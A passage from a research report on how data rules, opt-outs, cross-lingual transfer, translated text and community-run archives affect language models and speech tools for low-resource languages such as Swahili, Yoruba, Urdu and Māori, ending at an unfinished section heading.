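To score a pair of languages, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone, say Hindi. They then trained another model on an equal mix of Hindi and a second language, say French, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss. If the mixed model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them Hindi, the French has neither helped nor hurt, and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is +0.5, and if it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5.

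A negative score means that adding the second language made a model of this size worse at the target language than a model that had 42 billion tokens of the target language to learn from. Hardly any small language has that much text, so a negative score is not a sign that speakers would be better off with a model trained on their language alone. For Swahili, reaching 42 billion tokens would take about 55 passes through the text in MADLAD-400. The scores improve when the models have seen less text, which is closer to the position of a small language, and when the models are larger. Slightly negative scores are also normal. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not, so the ranking of helper languages is more useful than the sign of the score.

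A shared script makes the most difference to how much text in one language helps a model with another, followed by a shared language family. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese help one another, as do Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and, surprisingly, Hebrew for 11. Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026), in *ATLAS*, a summary on Google's research site, suggest that English, French and Spanish help so widely because the web has so much good and varied text in them. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted how much it was helped in return.

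Urdu and Pashto had markedly negative scores with all the other languages considered. Urdu's scores are striking because everyday spoken Urdu and Hindi are nearly the same language. But Hindi is written in Devanagari and Urdu in a form of the Arabic script, so a text model has few written words in common to learn from. If the scores are right, a rule that kept Urdu text from developers would harm Urdu speakers more than a similar rule would harm Malay speakers, who can benefit from the large supply of Indonesian text.

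The scores for Urdu and Pashto are estimates, however. The team measured pairs directly only among ten languages, all of which have more text than Urdu or Pashto. It then trained a statistical model to predict the other scores from the results of giving a multilingual model extra training in one language at a time. The predictions matched the measured pairs well, but nobody has checked them against measured pairs that include a small language. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also showed only a small Urdu gap in the tests by Monjur and colleagues, which suggests that a strong commercial model can manage Urdu whatever the language's transfer score. Developers choosing companion languages can download the scores, which the team released openly as MIT's *ATLAS Cross-Lingual Transfer Matrix* (2026).

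### Why small languages need someone else's model

A community that wants its own model can train one from scratch or continue training an existing multilingual model on its own text. Longpre and colleagues call the second option fine-tuning, although it uses general text, as pretraining does. They compared the two options using 2-billion-parameter models. The multilingual model they started from had already been trained on a trillion tokens in 420 languages.

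The fine-tuned model was ahead at first in every language the team compared. The model trained from scratch caught up only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The team has no clear explanation for the differences between languages. Larger models trained from scratch need more tokens to catch up. By the team's formula, a model four times the size would need about two and a half times as many. The exact number also depends on the starting model and its mix of languages.

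Small languages have far less text than this. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined three large collections for the 20 African languages with the most text and found 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili, 500 million of Hausa, 258 million of Yoruba and 92 million of Tswana. A developer would have to train a model on all the Swahili about 50 times to reach even the lower end of the crossover, and on all the Tswana more than 1,500 times.

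Opening the archives could help a great deal with fine-tuning, though it would not close this gap. At 150 words a minute and two to three tokens per word, 10,000 hours of transcribed radio comes to roughly 180 to 270 million tokens. That is about as much text as Yu and colleagues found for Yoruba, and two to three times what they found for Tswana. Justifying training from scratch would take several hundred times as much.

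In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft call training from scratch infeasible for low-resource languages. They instead adapted an existing multilingual model to Chichewa, the main local language of Malawi, and to Māori. For each language, they continued the model's pretraining on web pages in that language, English educational pages translated into it, and some of the original English. They then fine-tuned the model on requests and answers, and merged the result with the original model to preserve its other languages. The finished models beat strong multilingual ones by about 12% on average over 12 tests. Versions with 4 billion parameters outperformed a Google model nearly seven times their size.

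That project's native text came from the web, so a law on archives would not have stopped the project. The team also had a large language model rewrite all the training text, including the Māori pages, to clarify and expand it. This probably removed a lot of noise, but the model trained on it learned from a machine's version of what Māori speakers had written.

For languages with fewer than about 5 million words online, Zamir and colleagues recommend translation instead. Software translates the user's question into English, a large model answers it, and the software translates the answer back. When they tested this with Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada, accuracy was about 14% higher than when they asked the model directly in Inuktitut. The translation system was trained partly on news articles and children's books published in both Inuktitut and English, and a single publisher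 could withhold such a collection.

Some developers still train from scratch. In *Pearl-Chat*, Kambale and Sankara (2026) did so for Luganda, which more than 10 million people speak in Uganda, using about 3.3 million tokens, nearly half of them from the Bible. Part of the appeal is efficiency, because mainstream models split Luganda words into many fragments, which makes them slower and more expensive to run. On a ten-word test sentence, the Luganda tokenizer used 16 tokens, Llama 3's used 34 and GPT-4o's used 32. The model's test scores are very high, but they come from only six questions, and its near-perfect predictions on a few held-out dialogues look more like memorisation than fluency. The project is useful for teaching, and it does not contradict the ATLAS result.

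Communities that want control over their language technology are therefore likely to start from a model that a large company trained, often on text collected with little regard for data rules. Yu and colleagues started from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. They found that a model's initial strength in African languages poorly predicted its performance after further training. Qwen offers little support for these languages, yet an adapted Qwen model with 8 billion parameters was competitive with a Gemma model with 12 billion. A community that dislikes one company's terms may thus have a reasonable alternative, as long as several companies keep publishing open models.

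### The cost of adding a language

Even a developer with permission to use a small language's text has some reason to leave it out. Each added language competes for room in the model, and performance in the others can drop. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. The ATLAS team measured it by training models on 4 to 50 languages, with an equal amount of text from each, and fitting a second formula in which K is the number of languages and D the amount of text per language:

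$$L = L_{\infty} + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

The exponent φ was 0.11, so each extra language uses up some of the model's capacity. The exponent ψ was −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text as languages are added, because of transfer between them. To serve twice as many languages at the same quality, Longpre and Ebrahimi recommend making the model 1.18 times larger and using 1.66 times as much text in total, which is 17% less text per language. This takes roughly twice as much computation.

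On these figures, adding one language to a model that already has 100 would raise computing costs by about 1%. Even that small increase can exceed what a company expects to earn from a language whose speakers have little money. Data rules add paperwork, such as the contracts and consent forms that Kenyan law requires for transfers. A company with little interest in the language may then decide to leave it out. Data rules seem more likely to do harm this way than through the loss of tokens.

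*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) attributes the penalty mostly to limited model capacity and to the quality and distribution of the text, rather than to the number of languages. When developers repeat text in very small languages to give it more weight, they also repeat any errors in the web pages, and performance suffers. If text quality matters this much, a small but carefully checked collection would be worth more to a developer than its size suggests.

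### Machine-translated text

Developers who cannot get enough text in a language can also create it by translation. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens. The translated collection is 182 times larger for Maltese and 153 times larger for Irish than the biggest comparable open collection of native text (text originally written in the language) in each language.

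The team trained some small models on the translations and others on native web text, keeping everything else the same. On standard tests, averaged over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations needed 72% fewer tokens to match the final score of those trained on native text. With equal amounts of text, they scored about 15% higher.

The comparison has serious weaknesses, most of which the team points out, so it is weak evidence that native text has little bargaining value. The translations came from unusually good English pages and the native text from ordinary web pages, so the better source might explain the whole gain. Many of the tests are also translations from English, which favours a model that learned from translated English. Human judges more often found the models trained on native text more fluent in five of six languages, although the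 team treats this result as preliminary because some languages had few judgments. The team also did not test the languages with the least text, which are the ones that gained the most from translation.

For Norwegian, the team also used tests written by Norwegians. The models trained on native text did better throughout training at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the public broadcaster. The models trained on translated text did better on Norwegian versions of two American tests of common sense and school science. English pages can apparently teach a model general reasoning that it then uses in Norwegian, but they rarely mention the things a Norwegian quiz covers. The team recommends using translated text to supplement native text, not to replace it.

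Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, isolated the effect of translation by working in the opposite direction, into English. She trained small models on text machine-translated from 24 languages and compared them with models trained on ordinary English. English has good tests, and machines translate into it better than into small languages, so her results should show translated text at its best. She measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

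On ordinary English web pages, a model trained on a gigabyte of native text scored 15.3 (lower is better), and the best model trained on translated text, from Swedish, scored 21.0. No translated model matched the native ones on this measure, whatever the source language or the amount of text. On grammar, the same two models were close, at 75.4% and 74.4%. The translated text also had a smaller vocabulary, with 350,000 to 611,000 distinct words in a sample where native English had 836,000. Translated text may therefore teach a language's grammar fairly well but leave out many of its words.

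Yu and colleagues' results for African languages are also mixed. Further training on ordinary web text in the 20 languages greatly improved translation, but the larger Gemma model got slightly worse at mathematics and general knowledge. Adding computer code, mathematics and some translated text reversed the decline. The team also tested the smaller model with the code and mathematics but without the translations, and found that the translations made almost no further difference. The models' reasoning in Yoruba or Hausa seems to have improved mostly because of material that contained neither language.

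OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced those translations, so this method replaces dependence on a community's archive with dependence on an American company's translator, which must have learned the language from some other source. Translation systems learn best from parallel text, the same content in two languages, such as the multilingual notices that India's Public Records Act may cover.

Parallel text can also improve the model directly. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) describes English–Swahili models trained on parallel text, ordinary text, or one followed by the other. With 120 billion training tokens, models trained on both kinds scored higher on average than models trained on either kind alone. For Swahili, the better order was parallel text first.

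Even a bilingual word list can partly make up for missing text. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) presents a way of altering pretraining text that requires only a bilingual vocabulary, which already exists for over a thousand languages. The method improved models of five sizes. It helped most for languages far removed from the high-resource language, which are also the ones that ordinary transfer helps least. No plausible data rule could stop developers from using a published dictionary.

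### Model collapse

Models trained on machine-made web pages learn from the output of earlier models. Over several generations this can degrade them, as common patterns get stronger and rare ones disappear. Researchers call this model collapse. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that small languages are especially exposed because they have less human-written text to dilute the machine-made text, and their words and expressions are already rare in multilingual datasets.

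Jarvis and colleagues illustrate the harm from synthetic data with a theoretical model. In it, cutting a language model's loss to a tenth normally takes ten times as much data, but if a tenth of the data is synthetic, it takes a hundred times as much. A wealthy developer might pay for that, but a language with 92 million tokens doesn't have the extra text. They acknowledge that their theoretical model may be pessimistic, and that the most dramatic collapses in the literature often come from unrealistic experiments in which synthetic text replaces the original data instead of adding to it.

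There is little direct evidence for small languages. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) reports that repeated training on synthetic text made the models' writing less structurally rich, but the experiments used older models such as GPT-2, which learned mainly from English. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment in a language like Tswana. The conditions for this loss of richness may already exist on the web, though. Kunz cites earlier research that found a high share of machine-translated pages, especially in lower-resource languages. Idahl and colleagues warn that their collection could feed back into future translation systems, and label it as synthetic to reduce the risk.

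Jarvis and colleagues point out that automatic detectors used to filter out synthetic text may mistake unusual, genuine language for machine output. Recordings and documents from before the spread of machine translation don't need a detector. A broadcaster's tapes from the 1980s are certain to contain only what people said, while it is getting harder to be sure that text on the web was written by people. Whoever controls such tapes will probably see more demand for them from developers over time, even as transfer from other languages reduces the number of tokens a model needs.

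## What happens when restricted data is removed from training

The closest thing to a direct test of a data rule comes from websites that ask AI companies not to copy their pages. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers (programs that copy web pages) that should stay away. These opt-outs have spread quickly since mid-2023. An opt-out is a private request that a crawler can ignore, but when a developer honours it, the training set changes as it would under a law the developer obeyed. Researchers can test the effect by training one model with the excluded text and another without it.

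### The data compliance gap

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, ran this test on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages in English. They deleted every page from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, even if the site had allowed crawling when the page was copied. This removed 8% of the tokens. To measure the resulting difference in performance, which they call the data compliance gap, they trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. For one model, they also deleted the sites of 1,158 news publishers, which removed roughly another 4% of the tokens.

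| Training text | Average of ten tests | General knowledge (MMLU) | Resolving pronouns (WinoGrande) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | 42.5% | 32.0% | 52.2% |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8% | 32.0% | 57.5% |
| Also without news sites | 42.6% | 31.8% | 55.2% |

The filtered model's small lead comes entirely from the pronoun test, where random guessing would score 50%. Without that test, the unfiltered model would lead by 0.3 points. Neither difference means much, so the opt-outs seem to have had no visible effect on general ability.

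Removing the news sites did not hurt performance, even on questions about political claims or facts that change over time. The team attributes this to other sites republishing the same material. They searched the collection for passages of 50 consecutive tokens that also appeared in *New York Times* articles. Such passages were in 0.354% of documents before filtering and 0.267% afterwards. About three quarters of the overlap therefore remained after the newspaper's own site was removed, often on blogs that don't block crawlers.

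Medicine was the exception. The team took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of compliant text and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without pages from nine blocked medical sites such as WebMD. With those pages, its score rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions from biomedical research and from 44.5% to 46.9% on public-health and science claims. Restoring blocked news or mathematics sites helped much less. The medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and the ten news sites about 1 billion, so the medical sites may have helped more only because they held more text. Even so, the medical pages were only about 0.2% of the whole collection. If the result is real, a very small share of the text can supply a good part of what a model learns about one subject. The evidence is weak, though, because the gains are small and the biomedical research score did not improve in a shorter version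 of the experiment.

Complying with opt-outs also weakened the models' grasp of facts from tables and lists and made them less resistant to deliberately falsified claims. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions about *New York Times* articles, the compliant model scored 27.5% and the unfiltered one 28.9%, while guessing would score 25%. A compliant model trained on 17 times as much text scored 30.2%, so more text from other sources seems to have made up for the loss. Fan and colleagues caution that larger models memorise more and leave open whether the gap grows with model size.

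### A multilingual model that honours opt-outs

Several of the same researchers helped to build Apertus, a pair of open Swiss models that apply the rule at full scale. The models have 8 and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). The text covers 1,811 languages, about ten times as many as the other widely multilingual models listed in the paper, and about 40% of it is not in English. Later training used requests and answers in 149 languages.

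The team ranked websites by how much text they supplied, took the top million in English and the top million in other languages, and read each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers, they deleted its pages from every crawl back to 2013. The English collection shrank from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens, and the multilingual one from 47 to 45 trillion. High-resource European languages account for most of the multilingual loss.

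This suggests that opt-outs have done speakers of small languages very little harm so far, but the method would miss some losses. The team kept a site's pages if it could not find a robots.txt file, and it did not check sites outside the top million, which could easily exclude a Hausa news site with a few thousand pages. Small publishers may also be less likely to know that they can block AI crawlers.

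The amount of data removed depends heavily on how a rule treats sites that haven't stated a preference. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version of Apertus, which also learned from images and audio. For one collection of web pages with pictures, deleting sites known to have opted out removed about 2% of the material. Keeping only sites whose robots.txt files the team had on record would have removed about 96%. An opt-out rule allows the use of any site that hasn't objected, while Kenya's transfer conditions require consent or safeguards before personal data leaves the country. Where a law of that kind applies, it could remove far more text than the Apertus opt-out figures suggest.

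Developers' own choices can also remove more text than opt-outs do. For Apertus 1.5, the team kept the best-rated 10% of web pages in each of the 100 languages with the most text, and a 10% sample of the text in the rest. The smaller model's score for translating from English, measured from 0 to 100 by overlap with a reference translation, then fell from 53.2 to 47.5 for Tanzanian Swahili and from 50.7 to 44.2 for Kenyan Swahili. Its score for the standard written form of Romansh, a small Swiss language to which the team paid special attention, rose from 56.0 to 65.7. Both versions followed the same opt-out rule, so the rule does not explain the drop in Swahili. The heavier filtering may have caused it, or the images and audio used in training may have crowded out Swahili.

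The table compares the smaller Apertus 1.5 model with others of similar size. The top row shows scores before fine-tuning, and the other two rows show scores after.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six multilingual tests | 49.5% | 47.5% | 48.3% | 40.5% |
| General knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 59.4% | 56.9% | 74.6% | 46.4% |
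| Regional exam questions in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 56.9% | 53.2% | 70.9% | 38.4% |

Apertus does slightly better than the older Llama 3.1 and far better than OLMo 3, an American model whose training data is also public but which focuses on English. Xu and colleagues write that the gap between Apertus and Alibaba's Qwen model shrinks to two or three points on multilingual and cultural tests, but it is 14 or 15 points on the two knowledge tests in the table. The larger Apertus 1.5 model scores 66.5% on Global-MMLU, while Google's Gemma 4, with fewer than half as many parameters, scores 84.7%.

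These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of honouring opt-outs on performance, because Meta, Alibaba and Google keep their training data secret and the models differ in many other ways. Apertus shows that a developer can honour opt-outs and still build a respectable multilingual model. Its weakness on knowledge tests could come from missing text, but its makers also had far less money than Google.

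### Why the English results may not carry over

The English models in the compliance study had more text than they needed. The longest training runs used 1.7 trillion of the more than 4 trillion tokens available, so removing 8% of the collection changed which text the models trained on but not how much. But a developer working on Yoruba already uses nearly all the text available, so when a publisher withdraws, the developer has to train on less Yoruba or repeat what is left.

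Repeating training text seems to harm models even in languages that have a fair amount of it. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes models trained on a smaller, better-chosen part of the available text, repeated more often. This hurt performance in Arabic but not in high-resource languages. Yoruba and Luo have far less web text than Arabic, so their speakers would probably lose more from the same approach.

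Republication is also less likely to make up for the loss. If the *New York Times* disappears from a training set, hundreds of English sites still carry its facts. But if the only station that reports county news in Luo withdraws its website, nobody else is likely to have published the same stories in Luo. Some of the facts will exist in English or Swahili, and the ATLAS formula counts help from other languages, but a model cannot learn from that text how Luo speakers talk about a drought or a court case.

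The best evidence from outside English comes from Norwegian. In late 2023, organisations representing Norway's publishers asked the government for compensation if AI developers trained on their works, and researchers then measured what those works contribute. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) reports that adding books and newspapers tended to improve Norwegian models, while adding fiction tended to make them worse. The newspaper result conflicts with the English one, as one would expect if publishers' text is harder to replace in a smaller language. Norwegian is well resourced and has the support of a rich state, so the effect could be larger for languages with fewer resources.

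### The withdrawal of JW300

For many African languages, one religious publisher supplied most of the parallel text that developers had. The Jehovah's Witnesses translate their magazines into hundreds of languages, and researchers collected the translations from the group's website into a dataset called JW300. According to *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (2021), it has 109 million sentences in 343 languages, with 50,000 to 100,000 sentences for a typical low-resource language. *The Low-Resource Double Bind* (2021) counts 101 African languages in JW300 and calls it the largest source covering all the languages it tested. *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation* (2021) used 459,871 Yoruba-English sentence pairs from JW300 and 30,760 from the Bible, the other widely available source, so JW300 supplied 94% of the two combined.

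Masakhane, a network of African AI developers, built many of its translation systems on JW300. In 2023, lawyers at CIPIT, a centre for technology law at Strathmore University in Nairobi, checked whether this was allowed and found that the website's copyright notice prohibited text and data mining. The case study *Masakhane* reports that the network then asked for permission and the publisher refused. In *Licensing African Datasets to ensure support for Research and AI*, CIPIT's director, Omino, recalls the developers asking how an American organisation could own the copyright in text in African languages. Masakhane stopped using the data. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026), an audit of African language datasets, reports that OPUS, a large public library of parallel text, also removed JW300.

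A foreign publisher owned the text, and no state or language community made this decision. Speakers of the languages had no say over the text's release or its withdrawal. But the case shows what happens when a dominant supplier refuses permission, whatever its reasons.

Developers lost most of their parallel text in many languages. They also lost the common test sets that Masakhane's researchers had drawn from JW300 to compare results across African languages. However, many of JW300's sentences overlapped heavily, according to *AfroMT* (2021), which built a translation benchmark partly from it, so the raw sentence counts overstate its value as training data. Its subject matter was also narrow. *Neural Machine Translation for South Africa's Official Languages* (2020) describes systems trained only on JW300 that translated other JW300 sentences well in most of the languages but scored poorly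 on government documents, probably because their training text was religious.

The substitutes for JW300 are much smaller. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) describes using about 31,000 Bible verses per language where JW300 text was missing, including for Luo and Luganda, which JW300 had once covered. It also describes MAFAND-MT, a collection of 1,500 to 8,000 news sentences per language, which professional translators produced over one to four months. Even 8,000 sentences would be less than 2% of what JW300 held for Yoruba, but news is closer than religious magazines to what most people want to translate. CIPIT's *AI for Good* case study adds that the episode pushed Masakhane towards data that communities generate themselves.

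Nobody appears to have compared translation quality before and after the withdrawal. That would be hard to do now, because commercial models improved enormously over the same years and systems already trained on JW300 kept what they had learned from it. A company that had made its own copy of the website would also have lost nothing when OPUS removed the dataset. The withdrawal probably did the most harm to the people who checked the terms and asked permission. Text can also disappear without anyone restricting it. Van Gassen found that 402 of the 405 source links in a Congolese radio collection no longer work.

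### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers could measure the effect of withdrawing data with existing tools. They could start with *FineWeb2* (2025), the multilingual web collection that the Apertus team filtered. Its developers have already trained models on differently filtered versions of the text and ranked the filters across languages. Researchers would still need to filter the text by owner instead of by quality. An experiment on one language, such as Hausa, would need four versions of the training text.

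| Version | Hausa text it contains | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything | The starting point |
| Publisher removed | Everything except the largest publisher's pages | The effect of a realistic withdrawal |
| Publisher and copies removed | The same, without pages that republish the publisher's text | How far republication softens the loss |
| Random removal | Everything except an equal amount of text chosen at random | The effect of losing volume alone |

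Finding the copies would require searching the whole collection. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a full-text search index for the Apertus training data that could do this, and its tests included lower-resource languages such as Kabyle.

All four models should be the same size and be trained on the same number of tokens. The developers would fill the gap by repeating the remaining Hausa text, as they would in practice. They should train each version at least three times from different random starting points, because scores can vary by several points between runs, as they did on the pronoun test in the compliance study. They should also repeat the comparison with at least two model sizes, since larger models gain more from other languages. That comes to 24 training runs for each language. The ATLAS team did 774, so a large laboratory could afford this, as could a well-funded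 university using small models.

The researchers could imitate a national rule by removing every page that comes from one country. Deleting Kenyan Swahili and keeping Tanzanian Swahili would show whether Tanzanian text can replace Kenyan text. Many Kenyan sites end in .com, so web addresses don't reliably show which country a page comes from, and someone would have to sort the main publishers by hand.

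The models then have to be compared language by language, because an average over 50 languages would hide a collapse in one of them. The comparison should include English, where results should not change, and languages related to that of the removed text, which might do worse without it. It should use tests that speakers wrote, including questions about local facts, because translated American exams might miss what the publisher contributed. Fluent readers should also judge the models' writing.

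If removing the publisher's text hurts the model no more than removing the same amount of text at random, the text is valuable mainly for its volume. If it hurts much more, speakers lose more from a withdrawal and, for the same reason, the publisher has more bargaining power with developers.

The experiment would not test the effect of everything that data rules restrict, because web collections contain little of the broadcast archives, speech recordings and chat logs that national laws mostly cover. To measure the effect of those sources, researchers would have to add them to the training data, as the Norwegian team did. A public broadcaster deciding whether to open its archive could first commission a small version of this test, training a model on a few hundred hours of transcripts to see whether they improve it.

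## What community-run collections have achieved

Some language communities have built tools from recordings they control, while several African institutions have made larger collections and released them for free. Most of the published results are for speech recognisers, which turn speech into text, and synthetic voices, which read text aloud.

### Te Hiku Media's recogniser

Te Hiku Media is a radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand. It has broadcast since 1990 and belongs collectively to five tribes, as its staff explain in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022). The station recorded long interviews with elders, partly to keep the regional form of Māori alive. In 2013, it asked local elders how to share the recordings online. They agreed that the recordings should not stay on cassettes. The station built its own website for them because the big platforms claim rights over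 whatever people upload.

Transcribing the archive by hand was too slow, so the staff decided to build a speech recogniser, which requires labelled speech (recordings with exact transcripts). They first asked elders to come in and read phrases aloud, but this produced too little, so they ran a public campaign. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and read over 200,000 phrases, or more than 300 hours.

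The first recogniser had a word error rate of 14%, according to the abstract of *Kōrero Māori*, a talk the station gave at the University of Cambridge. That is about one wrong, missing or added word for every seven words spoken. The staff used DeepSpeech, a free toolkit from Mozilla.

Later figures come from *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (2024), by Leoni, Steven and colleagues, who all work at the station. Their training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the error rate fell from 27% to 10%. They also changed to a newer type of model, so the extra data does not explain the whole improvement. The 27% is higher than the earlier 14%, although both seem to describe early versions of the system, probably because the test was harder. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, describes the station's own test set, which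 includes four native speakers born before 1930 and people switching between Māori and English at community meetings.

NVIDIA, whose chips and software the station uses, reports 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English, but does not name the test. If accuracy means 100% minus the word error rate, the Māori figure implies an 8% error rate, close to the 10% that Leoni and colleagues report.

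The station's control shows most clearly in a version that the staff held back. They had trained it to cope better when one speaker takes over from another, and its overall error rate had improved. But the language specialists noticed that it could no longer reliably handle a regional accent that older versions could. Native speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like *hakarongo*, though the spelling stays the same. The new version sometimes spelled these words with an "h" and split them, turning *whakamua* (forward) into *haka mua*, which means nothing. The staff suspected the cause was 930 hours of English that they had recently added, in which an "h" sound is nearly always written "h". They added about 90 hours from the public campaign, which has plenty of regional accents, and over 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English. That fixed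 the spelling and lowered the error rate further.

Nine of the eleven people on the project are Indigenous, and the specialists can stop a release regardless of the error rate. A developer who looked only at the average error rate would probably have released the faulty version, which misrecognized the speech of the people whose recordings make up the archive.

### The comparison with Whisper

Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022, is the obvious rival. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* that OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell, quotes the Māori figure in *Māori language governance & removal*, a request for a version of Whisper without the Māori data. By that figure, Whisper was trained on about four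 times as much Māori speech as the station's first recogniser, although the station's training set later grew larger, if its English audio is counted.

It is hard to say which system works better. The Institute of Directors' *Future-proofing te reo with data science* repeats a claim from *Time* magazine that the station's recogniser outperforms those of the big technology companies, but it names no test comparing them. Leoni and colleagues compare only successive versions of their own model. A fair comparison would test both systems on the same recordings, and the choice of recordings would strongly affect the result.

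FLEURS, a public test that covers 102 languages, would be a poor choice for testing Māori speech recognition. Duncan and colleagues marked its Māori part as they would a student's work and found only four speakers, two of them with poor pronunciation, and sentences that followed English grammar. The translator had used *taumaha* for "heavy traffic", although the word describes a heavy object or a heavy heart. One speaker misread a sentence so badly that the recording no longer matched its transcript, which means a recogniser would lose marks for transcribing the speech correctly.

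But the station's own test has the opposite weakness. The people who built the recogniser chose the test recordings from the archive that supplied much of the training data, so the test favours their system even if they kept the test and training recordings separate. The result would still matter to people in the far north, since the test contains the kind of speech they want to transcribe. It would be weaker evidence of how well the system transcribes a Māori speaker from another region dictating a text message.

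The station's model also takes less computing power to run because it has 120 million parameters, compared with 1.55 billion in the large version of Whisper.

Anyone can download and adapt Whisper, whereas the station offers its recogniser as an online transcription service. It does not release its Māori data openly, and it decides on requests for access according to Māori custom. Others have still used its work. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes a trial in which the university's archive of Māori and Pacific recordings uses the tool for transcription. RNZ, the public broadcaster, has agreed to supply past radio recordings to improve the station's tools. According to the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, the station's recording app now also collects Hawaiian and Cook Islands Māori. NVIDIA credits the project with inspiring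 similar ones among Native Hawaiians and the Mohawk people of Canada. All this reuse went through an agreement or a personal contact, so it reaches fewer people than a download would.

### A synthetic voice in one dialect

Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, and his student Kingsley Eng built a synthetic Māori voice from much less material, according to a May 2026 article in *IEEE Spectrum*. The voice speaks Waikato-Maniapoto, a regional dialect. ChatGPT already writes fluent Māori, but in the standard form that schools and national television use.

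Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher, read aloud from books for four and a half hours. She then read a list of sentences and words, some very rare, that a Māori linguist had compiled. After cleaning, the recordings came to 7 hours and 45 minutes.

Eng got good results from little data partly by giving the model pronunciation rules at the start. He converted the text into phonemes, the distinct sounds of the language, with a free program that already had draft rules for Māori. Vowel length matters in particular because it distinguishes words such as *keke* (cake) and *kēkē* (armpit). He then tried three open-source designs and chose Piper, which runs locally without an internet connection.

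The voice has a word error rate of 6.78%. For synthetic speech, this usually measures how often a listener or a recogniser mistakes a word, so the figure cannot be compared with those for Te Hiku's recogniser. In a second test, 68 fluent speakers correctly told real recordings from synthetic ones 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some were Katipa's relatives, who know her voice well, so strangers might have done worse.

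It is still unsettled who should hold the voice. Under ordinary intellectual-property rules it belongs to Katipa, but Keegan regards it as something Katipa's ancestors handed down and wants her three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, to be its guardians. He was still discussing this with them in May 2026 and had not released the voice. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) had announced in September 2025 that it was nearly ready, and Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (2026) reported that it was still in testing in February. The public therefore could not use the voice for at least eight months after the announcement, partly because it was still being tested.

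Google gave the project money without conditions, which paid Katipa for her work. A company in Wellington donated hosting and computing power for a year, after which the tribes will need to find a way to pay for them. Keegan offers the method to other tribes as a template, and copying it would take one good reader, a linguist and a few weeks of recording.

### Ten hours of isiXhosa

Lelapa AI, a South African company, made the isiXhosa speech dataset ViXSD with Way With Words, a transcription firm, and the two companies share control of it. IsiXhosa has about 8 million native speakers, mostly in South Africa, but developers could find only about 61 hours of public recordings. ViXSD, described in *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025), added 10 hours. The companies paid eight speakers, four men and four women, to read articles from a government magazine into their own phones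 and laptops. Researchers and African companies can use the recordings for free, but other companies have to pay.

The team tested the data on MMS, an open speech recogniser from Meta that covers over a thousand languages. Further training on ViXSD lowered its error rate on the test recordings from 35.6% to 31.0% at best.

That is a real gain for less than eight hours of training data, but the evidence for it is thin. The test recordings last 40 minutes and come from two people. At the dataset's average speaking rate, they contain about 2,600 words, so the improvement amounts to about 120 fewer mistakes. The team also trained the model for three lengths of time, which gave error rates of 33.5%, 31.0% and 32.1%, and the headline figure is the best of these. With different speakers, the improvement could easily have been half or twice as large.

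Rajab and colleagues project that license fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year, but their assumptions do not support this. They assume that monthly fees start at 1% of the original cost and rise by 20% a quarter. If each new hour costs as much as the first ten did on average, a year of these fees would pay for fewer than two more hours. Any larger growth would have to come from grants or a few big customers.

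### WAXAL and African Next Voices

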